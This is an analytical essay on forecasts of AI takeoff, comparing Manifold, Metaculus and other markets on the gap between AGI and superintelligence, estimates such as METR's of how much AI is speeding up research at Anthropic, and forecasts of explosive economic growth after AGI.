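Prediction markets give much weaker evidence than Metaculus does about the time from AGI to superintelligence. A few small markets on Manifold are relevant, but they contradict one another. In February 2026, traders in one market put the chance of a fast takeoff before 2030 between 16% and 20%. In April 2025, Manifold's separate markets on the dates of AGI and superintelligence had medians almost five years apart. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, have no market on the interval.

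### Everything within six months

Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* requires that somebody create a superintelligence within six months of the first AGI, or that the first AGI itself be superintelligent. A superintelligence must also cause significant social, political or environmental disruption within the same six months. An AI counts as AGI if experts generally agree that it meets their criteria. The rules don't define superintelligence.

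The disruption condition adds little because it requires only one or two items from a list of examples that includes mass layoffs, advances in medicine and solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics. AI systems had already solved such problems by autumn 2026, so a superintelligence would almost certainly do the same. In practice, traders are betting on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months.

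| Answer | 2 March 2025 | 1 February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Before 2026 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Before 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| Before 2030 | 42% | 20% |
| After 2030, or never | 76% | 84% |
| Number of traders | 16 | 20 |

A takeoff can't happen both before 2030 and after it, so the prices of the last two answers should add up to at most 100%, or slightly less if the answers are read literally, because they leave out a takeoff during 2030. They added up to 118% in Manifold's snapshot from March 2025 and 104% in February 2026.

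The top two rows contain another error. In February 2026, "before 2025" had a higher price than "before 2026", although any takeoff before 2025 is also a takeoff before 2026. Both dates had passed by then, so both prices should have been close to zero. The price of "before 2025" was the same in both snapshots, although that deadline had already passed by the earlier one.

Manifold runs a separate yes-or-no market for each of these overlapping answers, so only trading keeps their prices consistent. In February 2026, a trader could have bought a NO share on "before 2030" for 0.80 mana and a NO share on "after 2030, or never" for 0.16, spending 0.96 in total. At least one of the two had to pay out a full mana, which guaranteed a profit of 0.04 mana. That is a return of about 4%, or roughly 1% a year if the trader had to wait until January 2030 for the payout. In a market this small, the trader's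 own purchases would also have closed most of the price gap before the trader could make much profit.

Traders have more reason to correct larger errors. The same pair of bets would have earned 22% in March 2025, and most of that discrepancy had gone by February 2026. The discrepancy between "before 2025" and "before 2026" was too small to be worth correcting. Traders had bet a total of about 1,700 mana on this market, less than twice the 1,000 mana that Manifold was offering each new user.

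The inconsistent prices still give a rough range for the chance of a fast takeoff before 2030. It was at most 16% if the 84% price was right, and 20% if the other price was right. The equivalent range in March 2025 was 24% to 42%, so the estimate fell over eleven months. The market doesn't give an overall probability of a fast takeoff, because "after 2030, or never" covers a fast takeoff in 2035, a slow takeoff, and no AGI at all.

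### Letting a poll decide

Another market relies on polls of Manifold users instead of experts. Its creator planned to ask them every month whether weak AGI exists and, from September 2024, to run a nearly identical poll about weak superintelligence. "Weak" here means only that the system need not be able to manipulate the physical world. The market resolves to NO if, after the first month in which more people answer yes than no on AGI, seven months or more pass before the same happens for superintelligence. Otherwise it resolves to YES, even if superintelligence gets its majority first, so traders know how a negative interval would count, unlike forecasters on the Metaculus questions.

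When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed. If the trend had continued, they would have become a majority in February 2025, and the market's time limit would have expired in September 2025.

The polls define neither AGI nor superintelligence, so this market measures the time between two changes of opinion. Suppose 33% of respondents believe in AGI and 5% in superintelligence. If both shares rise by three percentage points a month, the majorities come a little over nine months apart and the market resolves to NO. If both rise by five points a month, the majorities come less than six months apart and it resolves to YES. Opinion could move faster because AI improved faster, but also because of a popular product launch or looser use of the words. A single unusual month is enough to start the period being measured, and people who have bet on the market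 can vote in the polls.

Poll results and market forecasts about AGI can also differ. A third of poll respondents said that AGI existed in 2024, but Manifold's market on AGI before 2025 resolved to NO, and in April 2025 Manifold traders gave only a 4% to 5% chance of AGI before 2026. Businesses also have their own definitions of AGI. The consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) that OpenAI's Astra model met the definition of "competent AGI" that Forrester had published 13 months earlier.

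Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* has a yearly poll, and had six traders in April 2026. Its creator defends polling by arguing that nobody knows which criteria for AGI people will eventually settle on, so it makes sense to leave the definition to them. That is reasonable for a market about how people will use a word, but less useful for anyone who wants to know how long developers will have to test human-level systems. The polls also depend on someone to run them, and one trader had to ask whether it was time for the 2024 poll because the person responsible was on hiatus.

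### A gap of almost five years

The Manifold user RemNi has created a long series of markets on whether AGI will arrive before a given year, and a shorter series on artificial superintelligence (ASI). The two series use compatible definitions. *Will we get AGI before 2030?* defines AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and *Will we get ASI before 2031?* defines ASI as a system that is distinctly better than the best humans in every field. Neither definition mentions robotics, and both require the system to be publicly announced before 1 January of the given year.

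These were the prices on 17 April 2025:

| Before 1 January | AGI | ASI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 29% | 8% |
| 2029 | 48% | 13% |
| 2030 | 60% | 24% |
| 2031 | 63% | 33% |
| 2032 | 68% | 41% |
| 2033 | 69% | 47% |
| 2034 | 73% | 50% |
| 2035 | 74% | 54% |
| 2036 | 76% | 59% |

The price of AGI rises from 48% at the start of 2029 to 60% at the end. At a steady rate, it would reach 50% at about the beginning of March 2029, which is the median. The ASI median is 1 January 2034, four years and ten months later. That gap is about twice the median interval on Metaculus that summer.

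The result is sensitive to small price changes. Eight days earlier, when ASI before 2030 was priced at 16% rather than 24%, the same calculation gave medians of November 2028 and May 2033, a difference of 53 months. The market on ASI before 2031 had only 63 traders, compared with 224 for AGI before 2030. The AGI series also contains an error, since both snapshots price AGI before 2039 at 78%, lower than the 79% for AGI before 2038.

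The difference between the median dates for AGI and ASI isn't necessarily the median interval between them. It would be if ranking the possible futures by AGI date gave the same order as ranking them by ASI date. On that assumption, the interval would also be longer in futures where AGI comes later, because the two series reach 25% about two years and four months apart and 59% about six years apart.

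Without that assumption, the prices support a weaker conclusion. Traders gave a 60% chance of AGI before 2030 and a 33% chance of ASI before 2031. Even if ASI before 2031 always meant AGI before 2030, there would still be a 27% chance that AGI arrives before 2030 and ASI does not follow within a year. So if AGI came before 2030, the chance of waiting more than a year for ASI was at least 27 out of 60, or 45%. Overall, an interval of a year or less could still have been more likely than a longer one, since the prices are consistent with a chance of up to 73%.

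Market prices for superintelligence before 2030 conflict with those for a fast takeoff before 2030. A fast takeoff by then requires superintelligence by then, so it can't be more likely. But traders priced a fast takeoff before 2030 at 42% in March 2025, and in April they priced superintelligence before 2030 at 16% and then 24%. Traders in the fast-takeoff market might have had a looser idea of superintelligence, which could explain some of the gap, but thin trading is the simpler explanation.

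Some traders thought the gap between the medians was too long. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, Akram Choudhary made the usual case for a fast takeoff and added that investors would have a huge incentive to fund the step from AGI to ASI. One reply raised the usual objection about hardware, as well as shortages of data and energy and diminishing returns, but its writer still considered five years near the upper end of the plausible range. Another trader expected the race to superintelligence to occupy governments from 2027 to 2031.

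The AGI prices have fallen a long way since then. AGI before 2029 was at 29% on 18 April 2026. AGI before 2028 was at 15% on 9 May, down from 29% a year earlier, according to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*. A rule change may be partly responsible. In November 2025 a moderator tied these markets to Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, whose description calls its definition of AGI "a work in progress". If that market resolves to NO for a given year and every earlier year, RemNi's market does too. If it resolves to YES, the moderators still have to look at the details. An AI therefore has to pass two judgements, which should lower the price even if traders' views about AI haven't changed.

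### Real money, but no market on the interval

The closest contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket are bets on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. *When Will We Reach AGI*, an article in The Information apparently from late 2025, reported that traders on the two sites put the chance of an announcement in the following year at 11% to 15%.

Markets on whether a company will announce AGI are a poor measure of when AGI will arrive. Early in 2025, Polymarket traders gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year and Kalshi traders gave 24%, while Manifold traders gave only a 14% chance that anyone would build it, according to *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures. The blog suggests that OpenAI might announce AGI early for publicity. A similar contract on superintelligence would have the same weakness, and the time between the two announcements would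 depend partly on a company's marketing plans.

These exchanges handle a lot of money, but so far very few of their bettors have bet on what happens after AGI. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) argues from both theory and experience that more bettors make a market more accurate. Gouker's *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (2026) put Kalshi's trading volume from July to September 2026 at about $142 billion, of which some $68 billion involved parlays, bets that combine several outcomes. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, apparently written in late 2025.

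### Bets that pay out too late

Bets on superintelligence can tie up mana on Manifold for years. In a 2022 comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone apparently from Manifold's team acknowledged that this can make ten-year markets inaccurate. A much longer Manifold market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, closes in 2300 and is about whether a single superintelligence will become more powerful than any government.

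The effect on prices can be large even over four years. Suppose a trader could earn 10% a year on other bets and, in February 2026, sees a price of 20% for a fast takeoff before 2030. By January 2030, mana invested elsewhere would have grown by about 46%. A YES share costs 0.20 mana, which would have grown to 0.29, so the trader should buy YES only if they think the probability is above 29%. A NO share costs 0.80 mana, which would have grown to 1.17, more than the share can pay, so the trader shouldn't buy NO even if they are certain there will be no fast takeoff. For traders like this, a price of 20% is compatible with any belief between 0% and 29%. Loans to traders shrink this range, but only while Manifold offers them.

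Another problem for people who bet on a fast takeoff is that they get paid only after superintelligence arrives, when money might no longer be important or nobody might be left to collect it. In Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?*, the creator promised to judge whether a system was superintelligent by the "I know it when I see it" standard. A commenter replied that the creator wouldn't be able to decide because the superintelligence would have killed them.

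Suppose a trader believes that a fast takeoff has a 40% chance, and that mana will be worthless in half of the cases where it happens. A YES share is then worth only 0.20 mana to them. NO shares aren't discounted this way, because they pay out when mana still has value. The market price can therefore be well below the probability that traders assign to a fast takeoff.

This may also widen the gap between the AGI and ASI dates, because winnings are more likely to be worthless after ASI than after AGI. If the ASI prices of April 2025 were a fifth below the probabilities traders believed and the AGI prices were accurate, the ASI median would move from January 2034 to November 2031, and the gap would shrink from 58 months to about 33.

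Nobody knows how strong this effect is on Manifold, where many people trade for fun or reputation and can enjoy both before a market resolves. Traders have still bought YES in Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?*, a market on whether AI will pass AGI and then rapidly improve itself until it vastly exceeds human abilities. The price rose from 59% in January 2025 to 78% in October. Only three traders joined in that time, bringing the total to 15, so a few enthusiasts could account for the whole rise.

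## How much do forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research?

Forecasting platforms have almost no forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research, even though the time from AGI to superintelligence depends heavily on it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimated in November that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, to about 1.7 times its earlier pace.

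Suppose that after AGI, superintelligence needs five more years of research at the pace people would work without AI. If AI makes research ten times faster from the first day, the work takes six months. If the speedup instead starts at 2x and doubles every six months, the work takes about 13 months. The first six months cover 1.4 years' worth of research, the next six cover 2.9, and the rest takes about one more month at over eight times the unassisted pace.

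Both times get longer if research becomes harder or computing power is scarce. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the remaining work might be twice as much as expected. They also need computing power for experiments. In a common simple model, labour and computing power matter equally. If AI multiplies the labour by ten and the supply of computing power doesn't change, research speeds up by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2.

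| Obstacle | Constant tenfold speedup | 2x at first, doubling every six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 months | 13 months |
| Twice as much work | 12 months | 18 months |
| Scarce computing power (the speedup applies only to labour) | 19 months | 21 months |
| Both | 38 months | 31 months |

Doubling the work adds only five months in the right-hand column, because by then research is running at nine to sixteen times its unassisted pace. But that column assumes the speedup keeps doubling on schedule. If the speedup grows because AI is improving, anything that slows research also delays the doublings, and the real times would be longer.

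The same arithmetic turns an interval forecast into a speedup. If five years of research remain, Metaculus's newest median of 28.1 months implies an average speedup of 2.1x, and the lower quartile of 8.45 months implies 7.1x. If ten years remain, the figures are 4.3x and 14x. The upper quartile of 117 months is longer than five years, so forecasters who expect an interval that long must think that more research remains or that something will delay it. We can't infer the speedup a forecaster expects from the interval alone, because the interval also depends on how much research they think remains.

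### The questions on the platforms

Six Manifold markets come close to the subject, but none is about how many times faster AI research will become. In February 2026, a sidebar on Manifold showed a 25% chance that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer before 2027. That ability doesn't translate directly into speed, because models that can do the whole job only at great expense might speed up research much less than models that can do nine tenths of it cheaply.

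Two of the markets concern AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, in which AI agents start to automate AI research in 2027 and soon become superintelligent. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecasters estimate how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then adjust for how much they expect AI to speed up the work along the way. They express this speedup as an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI than with human researchers alone. Their starting milestone is the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In the scenario, it arrives in March 2027.

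Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* covers a similar question, with a deadline of January 2027. The AI must be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing and monitoring systems. However, the market's creator exempted technical work specific to AI research, which matters most for a research speedup. In June 2026 the price was 8%, with 54 traders, according to Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets. One trader explained a NO bet by writing "If Yes we are doomed therefore no", so the price may partly reflect doubts about being able to collect winnings from a YES bet.

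Manifold's market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* had 61 traders in March 2026. Its five answers ranged in probability from 9%, for China's government nationalising AI research, to 70%, for the prediction about the revenue of the scenario's fictional leading company. The answer closest to research, that AI would be able to do everything taught in a computer science degree, was at 48%.

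The other three markets are further away from the subject:

- In September 2025, a sidebar on Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* showed a 52% chance that in 2028 it would be obvious that software engineers were not ten times as productive as in 2022. This concerns individual workers, most of whom don't work on AI.
- Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* copies a Metaculus question about discontinuous progress around human-level AI, meaning a single advance that pushes some measure far above its trend. It stood at 76% in December 2025, with 15 traders. A research speedup can be gradual, though, and a human breakthrough could cause a discontinuity.
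- A market on Manifold about progress towards AI that builds better AI cites the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that generates ideas, runs experiments, and writes and reviews papers without human input. A system can do all of this without speeding up research, if the papers aren't useful.

Metaculus has a series of 16 questions on AI 2027. The series covers milestones in AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. A forecast date for a milestone such as the superhuman coder implies a speedup only if the forecaster also says how much such a coder would speed up AI research.

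Questions are scarce on other subjects too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus have only a small sample of questions, on matters of general interest. But it is unusually hard to write a resolvable question about research speedups, because nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI, and most of the relevant data is confidential.

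METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked a more direct question in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The participants then estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. A platform could adopt this wording, but someone would have to measure the pace of progress inside the leading companies.

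### A measurement from inside one company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the speed-up after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about fifteen interviews with its staff. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

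The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that this amounts to two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

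Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers gives 1.4x. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend.

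METR is less certain about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. It confidently rules out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives some independent support for the role of other factors. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Such models can speed up progress on benchmarks even if people do all the research.

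Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. I therefore put much more weight on the finding that progress has accelerated than on the share METR assigns to AI.

METR's estimate of progress covers "well-specified" tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. An AI must also do well on messy tasks to count as superintelligent, so if performance on those tasks improves at the old pace, it could determine when the interval from AGI to superintelligence ends.

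METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. A forecasting platform could ask when Anthropic will declare this threshold met, although the answer would depend on the company's judgement of itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Shortly before that report, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the main threshold.

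### Ten times the work, twice the progress

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, and Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.

AI models improve as companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If methods contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra is uncertain how much of the acceleration would come from AI, so she uses a range of 2x to 3x.

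Better methods in turn require labour and experiments. In the simple model used earlier, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in research speed, or 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the necessary increase in labour reaches about 10x after several months of this. Anthropic's employees informally report about 12x.

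If AI doubles what researchers get done, research goes about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress goes only about 1.2 times as fast if improved methods normally account for half of that progress. A forecaster who says "2x" could therefore mean very different things, depending on whether they are measuring researchers' output, the speed of research, or overall progress.

In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools affected their own work. The median participant reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x. One reason for such a gap is that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. When asked about different dates using the same wording, participants put the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. Under the simple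 assumptions above, even a 2.5x increase would speed up overall progress by only about 1.3x.

Code output is an even less reliable guide to how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

| What became faster or greater | Estimate | Date | Source |
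| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of people's own work | 3x | Spring 2026 | METR, survey |
| Value of people's own work | 1.4x to 2x | Spring 2026 | METR, survey |
| Code merged per engineer | 8x | April to June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Researchers' labour at Anthropic | about 12x | Autumn 2026 | Staff reports in Cotra |
| Overall progress at Anthropic, from all causes | about 2x | October 2026 | METR, assessment |
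| Overall progress at Anthropic, due to AI | 1.7x | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |

Earlier forecasts differ partly because some are about research labour and others are about overall progress. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected AI to speed up labour, specifically research engineering at the leading companies, by perhaps 2x by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. These forecasts are consistent, since doubling the labour speeds up progress by about 1.2x. In spring 2026, Todd likewise thought in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much.

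Manifold's market on software engineers has the same problem. Even if traders were sure that engineers would be ten times as productive in 2028, AI progress might be only twice as fast, or less, because writing software is only part of AI research.

### The AI Futures Project's reading

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's 2x with its guess that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup to get a speedup of 1.7x due to AI. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives about the same number, 1.74x, while taking 80% of the extra pace gives 1.8x. The choice of formula matters much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. With the first formula, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x becomes 1.2x to 2.4x, and the 1.4x that METR got with all developers' models becomes 1.3x, which is at the top of the range that Greenblatt had expected.

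A speedup of 1.7x surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least that much in November, even under Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) measured how much faster AI made programmers and assumed that the gain, meaning the speedup minus one, grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a coding speedup of 2x and a gain that doubles every five months. Three months later, the coding speedup would be about 2.5x. Even if AI sped up all other research labour by as much, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast under Cotra's simple assumptions. If the gain kept doubling every five months, the coding speedup would reach 20x about 21 months after August, in spring 2028. The group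 treats 20x as roughly the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

In spring 2026, the AI 2027 team graded the research speedup at only 17% of what its own scenario had predicted for that point, Second Thoughts reported. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher (an AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team) to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

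A result this surprising can mean that the model was wrong, that the measurement is too high, or some of both. Suppose someone fully trusted the August model, and so gave a 4% chance that the speedup had reached 1.7x. If METR were five times as likely to publish an estimate this high when the speedup really was that large, the chance would rise to only 17%. For it to pass 50%, METR would have to be more than 24 times as likely to do so. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable because it is based largely on their own guesses. But how much they updated also depends on how far they trust METR's estimate, and the best evidence for that estimate is secret.

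In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks people who paid attention to what AI companies said about their progress should have shortened their timelines months earlier.

Metaculus's newest interval figures date from 26 October 2026 at the latest, ten days before METR published its assessment, so they can't reflect it. If AI is already speeding up progress by 1.7x, some of the acceleration is happening before weak AGI, when the interval starts, and it brings both weak AGI and superintelligence closer. The length of the interval depends on how the speedup changes after weak AGI arrives. If five years of research remain at that point and the speedup stays at 1.7x, superintelligence takes another 35 months. If the speedup doubles every six months from that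 level, superintelligence takes another 14 months.

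## How soon after AGI do forecasters expect explosive economic growth?

In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecaster expected world output to first grow 25% in a single year about 3.35 years after AGI. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year. Economic growth is a useful second measure of takeoff because statistics agencies publish it, whereas most of the evidence on research speed stays inside AI companies. But the platforms' forecasts of when nearly the same growth event will happen can differ by decades.

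### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that the criteria for takeoff are generally ambiguous. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a measurable one. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, and he expected the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

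Even this slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. Output has to grow by 18.9% a year to double in four years, while at 3% a year doubling takes 23 years. The four-year doubling must be "complete" before the one-year doubling begins, because any one-year doubling lies inside some four-year interval in which output also doubles.

AI can improve steadily, with no sudden breakthrough, and still fail Christiano's test for slow takeoff, according to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. The post divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose the non-AI part grows at 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, total output grows by a factor of 2.2 in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, the factor is only 1.7, so takeoff is fast.

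About a month after the essay appeared, Metaculus opened a question with Christiano's wording, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018). In April 2025, its 221 forecasters gave a 57% chance of yes, meaning a slow takeoff, and the figure was the same that October. In September 2025, 45 forecasters gave a 61% chance of yes on the eight-year version, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete* (2022).

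In October 2025, forecasters gave a 43% chance of a yes on WilliamKiely (2020), *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?*, so the figures above don't mean that they expect explosive growth. A one-year doubling would also count as a yes. The forecast on Christiano's question is above 43%, which would be inconsistent if that question treated "neither doubling by 2050" as a no. Its forecasters are probably considering only the futures in which output does explode. If so, the two forecasts imply about a 25% chance of a slow takeoff by 2050, an 18% chance of a fast one and a 57% chance of neither.

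### What a negative interval means

Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) directly measures the time from AGI to the first 25% jump. The table also includes a second Metaculus question, on average growth five years after AGI, and gives quartiles in brackets.

| Snapshot | Years from AGI to the 25% jump | Forecasters | Growth five years after AGI | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
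| September 2024 | 3.43 | – | – | – |
| January 2025 | 3.96 (-1.94 to 14.8) | 63 | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | 4.16 | – | 9.45% (3.91 to 23.3) | 32 |
| October 2025 | 3.40 (-1.56 to 13.9) | 65 | 8.61% (3.54 to 19.2) | 33 |
| February 2026 | 4.07 (-1.24 to 16.4) | 66 | – | – |
| July to October 2026 | 3.35 | 69 | 7.41% (3.38 to 11.6) | 35 |

A negative value means that the jump comes before AGI. In January 2025, forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come at least 1.9 years before AGI. Interpolating between the quartiles puts the overall chance of a jump before AGI at about a third in January 2025 and 31% in February 2026.

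Explosive growth could come before AGI if AI systems transformed factories, laboratories and offices but still didn't meet part of the definition of AGI, such as passing for human in a two-hour conversation. A rebound from a slump wouldn't count as explosive growth, because output has to be 25% above its level in every earlier year.

In January 2025, forecasters put 4.9% on the jump in economic growth coming more than fifty years before AGI, though it is hard to imagine what would cause such growth and still leave AGI half a century away. Metaculus's bell-shaped curves may partly explain this, since a forecaster who widens one to allow for a jump thirty years after AGI also adds probability to a jump long before it.

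The median forecast has stayed between 3.3 and 4.2 years since 2024. The latest value, from Metaculus in July 2026, is almost the same as the first, although the forecast date for AGI changed considerably in between.

### Do the growth forecasts agree with each other?

The two latest medians, a jump after 3.35 years and 7.41% growth, can both be right, because one year of 25% growth and four years of 3% growth average about 7.1% a year.

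But that requires a strange boom, in which output jumps once and growth immediately returns to normal. If growth stays at 25% for one more year, the five-year average is 11.3%, close to the upper quartile of the growth forecast. If growth rises gradually, say from 3% to 7%, 14%, 25% and 40%, the average is 17%. If the question refers to growth in the fifth year alone, the median forecasts imply that the boom is mostly over less than two years after it starts.

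Forecasters used to think a sustained boom was more likely. In June 2025, the upper quartile on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024) was 23.3%. It has since halved, to 11.6% in Metaculus' newest listing. Only three more people had joined by then, but the weighting formula gives forecasts made since June 2025 at least 27% of the weight. With so few forecasters, the fall may reflect the views of a handful of people.

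The question also excludes some of the most extreme futures. It belongs to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series whose questions assume, unless otherwise stated, that AGI does not cause human extinction. Will Aldred, then at Metaculus, put his own probability of doom at around 60% when he announced the series in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. Someone with that view would be forecasting growth only for the outcomes they consider less likely. The assumption should matter much less for the typical Metaculus forecaster, since the median chance of extinction within five years of AGI was 1% in the newest listing.

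Matthew Barnett's *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* covers a longer period. The question is whether growth will reach 30% in at least one of the fifteen years after human-level AI. The forecast was 57% in September 2024 and 58% in October 2025, when Metaculus showed 174 forecasters. These forecasts are fairly consistent with those for the 25% jump. Interpolating the October 2025 quartiles for that jump gives a 33% chance that it first happens before AGI and a 43% chance that it first happens in the fifteen years after. The 58% forecast is consistent with this if, in some of the futures where growth takes off before AGI, it also exceeds 30% in one of the fifteen years after AGI.

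Economists expect much slower growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability. Under that scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year from 2045 to 2049, the median superforecaster by 4.0% and the median AI expert by 5.3%. Even the AI experts' 90th-percentile forecasts had a median of only 9.3%.

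The economists' most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about long-run growth came more from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy than from different views of how fast AI would improve. A low growth forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster expects a slow takeoff in capabilities.

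### Adding the interval to the AGI date

Adding the median interval to the median date of strong AGI gives a rough date for the 25% jump. Metaculus has separate questions on when output will first exceed 130% of its previous peak and when transformative AI will arrive. Each column below uses snapshots from about the same time.

| | Autumn 2024 | October 2025 | February 2026 | July to October 2026 |
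| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong AGI | about January 2032 | June 2033 | April 2033 | November 2030 |
| Years to the 25% jump | 3.43 | 3.4 | 4.07 | 3.35 |
| Sum of the two | mid-2035 | late 2036 | May 2037 | March 2034 |
| Transformative AI | – | May 2042 | May 2040 | – |
| First 30% jump | March 2051 | January 2055 | October 2059 | – |
| Four-year doubling before 2050 | 34% | 43% | – | – |

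The February figures come from pages that Longterm Wiki saved on February 26. In those figures, the 30% jump comes 22 years after the sum for the 25% jump. Once an economy is growing by 25% a year and accelerating, it shouldn't take two decades to reach 30%. Using weak AGI as the starting point would widen the gap.

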